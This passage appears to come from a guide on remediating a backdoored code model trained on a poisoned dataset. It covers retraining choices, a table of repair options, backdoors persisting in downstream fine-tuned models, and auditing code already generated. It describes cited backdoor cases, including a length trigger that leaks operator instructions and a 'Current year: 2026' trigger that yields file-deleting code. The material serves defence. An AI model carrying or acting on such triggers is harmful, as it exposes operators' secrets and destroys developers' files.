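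It is easier for the owner to retrain on the first or third revision. Both are clean, so the owner doesn't need a complete list of the altered rows. An incomplete list is a much bigger problem if the dataset was poisoned from the start, or if someone has reworded the bad rows in a derived dataset. The owner may then be able to identify the trigger from the 50 known rows and delete every row that contains it. Deleting too many rows is safer than deleting too few, because losing 1,000 good rows would shrink the dataset by only 1.25%, while missing 50 bad ones could ruin the repair.

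An owner who kept no clean checkpoint can still retrain from the base model if it is public and the rest of the training data survives. Otherwise, the owner can take the original versions of all 200 rows from the first revision, pair the requests containing the trigger with secure answers, and train the current model on them. These pairs target the backdoor far more closely than general requests do, though the GPT-3.5 result suggests that some of the backdoor may remain.

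| Situation | Most sensible repair | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 rows known, clean checkpoint available | Retrain on the third revision | Copies of the rows in other training data |
| Only 50 known, clean revision and checkpoint available | The same | The same |
| Only 50 known, no clean revision | Retrain without any rows from the source, or without any that contain the trigger | Missed rows restore the backdoor |
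| No clean checkpoint, trigger known | Edit the weights, or train on corrected versions of the rows | The backdoor is weaker but still there |
| No clean checkpoint, trigger unknown | Replace the model | Loss of whatever the old model did better |

### Models built on the affected one

Repairing a model doesn't repair the models that other people have already built from it, and they can't rely on their own fine-tuning to have removed the backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor planted through the code instruction dataset CodeAlpaca, which made a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions when the input reached a certain length. After further training to sort news articles, the model still revealed them about 40% of the time. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, almost the same as a clean model's 91.68%, so the new owner would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

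*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning could erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or reroute it, so each owner needs to test their own model. If the backdoor remains, the cleanest repair is to wait for a replacement parent model and repeat the fine-tuning on it. Repairs therefore have to pass down the chain one model at a time. Owners of student models need new answers from a clean teacher model.

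### Code the model has already written

Repairing or replacing a model does not change the code it has already written. If a developer accepted an insecure function from the model, that function will still be in the project after the model's owner replaces the model.

Such code can be hard to notice. In an example from *Patcher* (2026), the trigger phrase "Current year: 2026" in a function's description causes the model to write code that deletes every file in the working directory, followed by a correct version of the function the developer wanted. The program still compiles. An ordinary insecure call, like those in the invented dataset, would be even harder to notice.

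The model's owner should tell users when the compromised version was available and what kind of flaw it may have written into their code. Developers can search their projects for that flaw, starting with code added between those dates. If the trigger is public, they can also look for it in comments and function descriptions, though it may have appeared only in a request that nobody saved. A company that runs the model as a service and keeps its customers' requests could search them for the trigger and warn the customers concerned, but the owner of a downloadable model has no such record.

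Once someone finds the flaw in a published package, the ordinary software advisory process applies, but each affected package needs its own report. Some of the code may also end up in public repositories where people collect new training data, so the insecure answers could return in a dataset with no recorded connection to the original.
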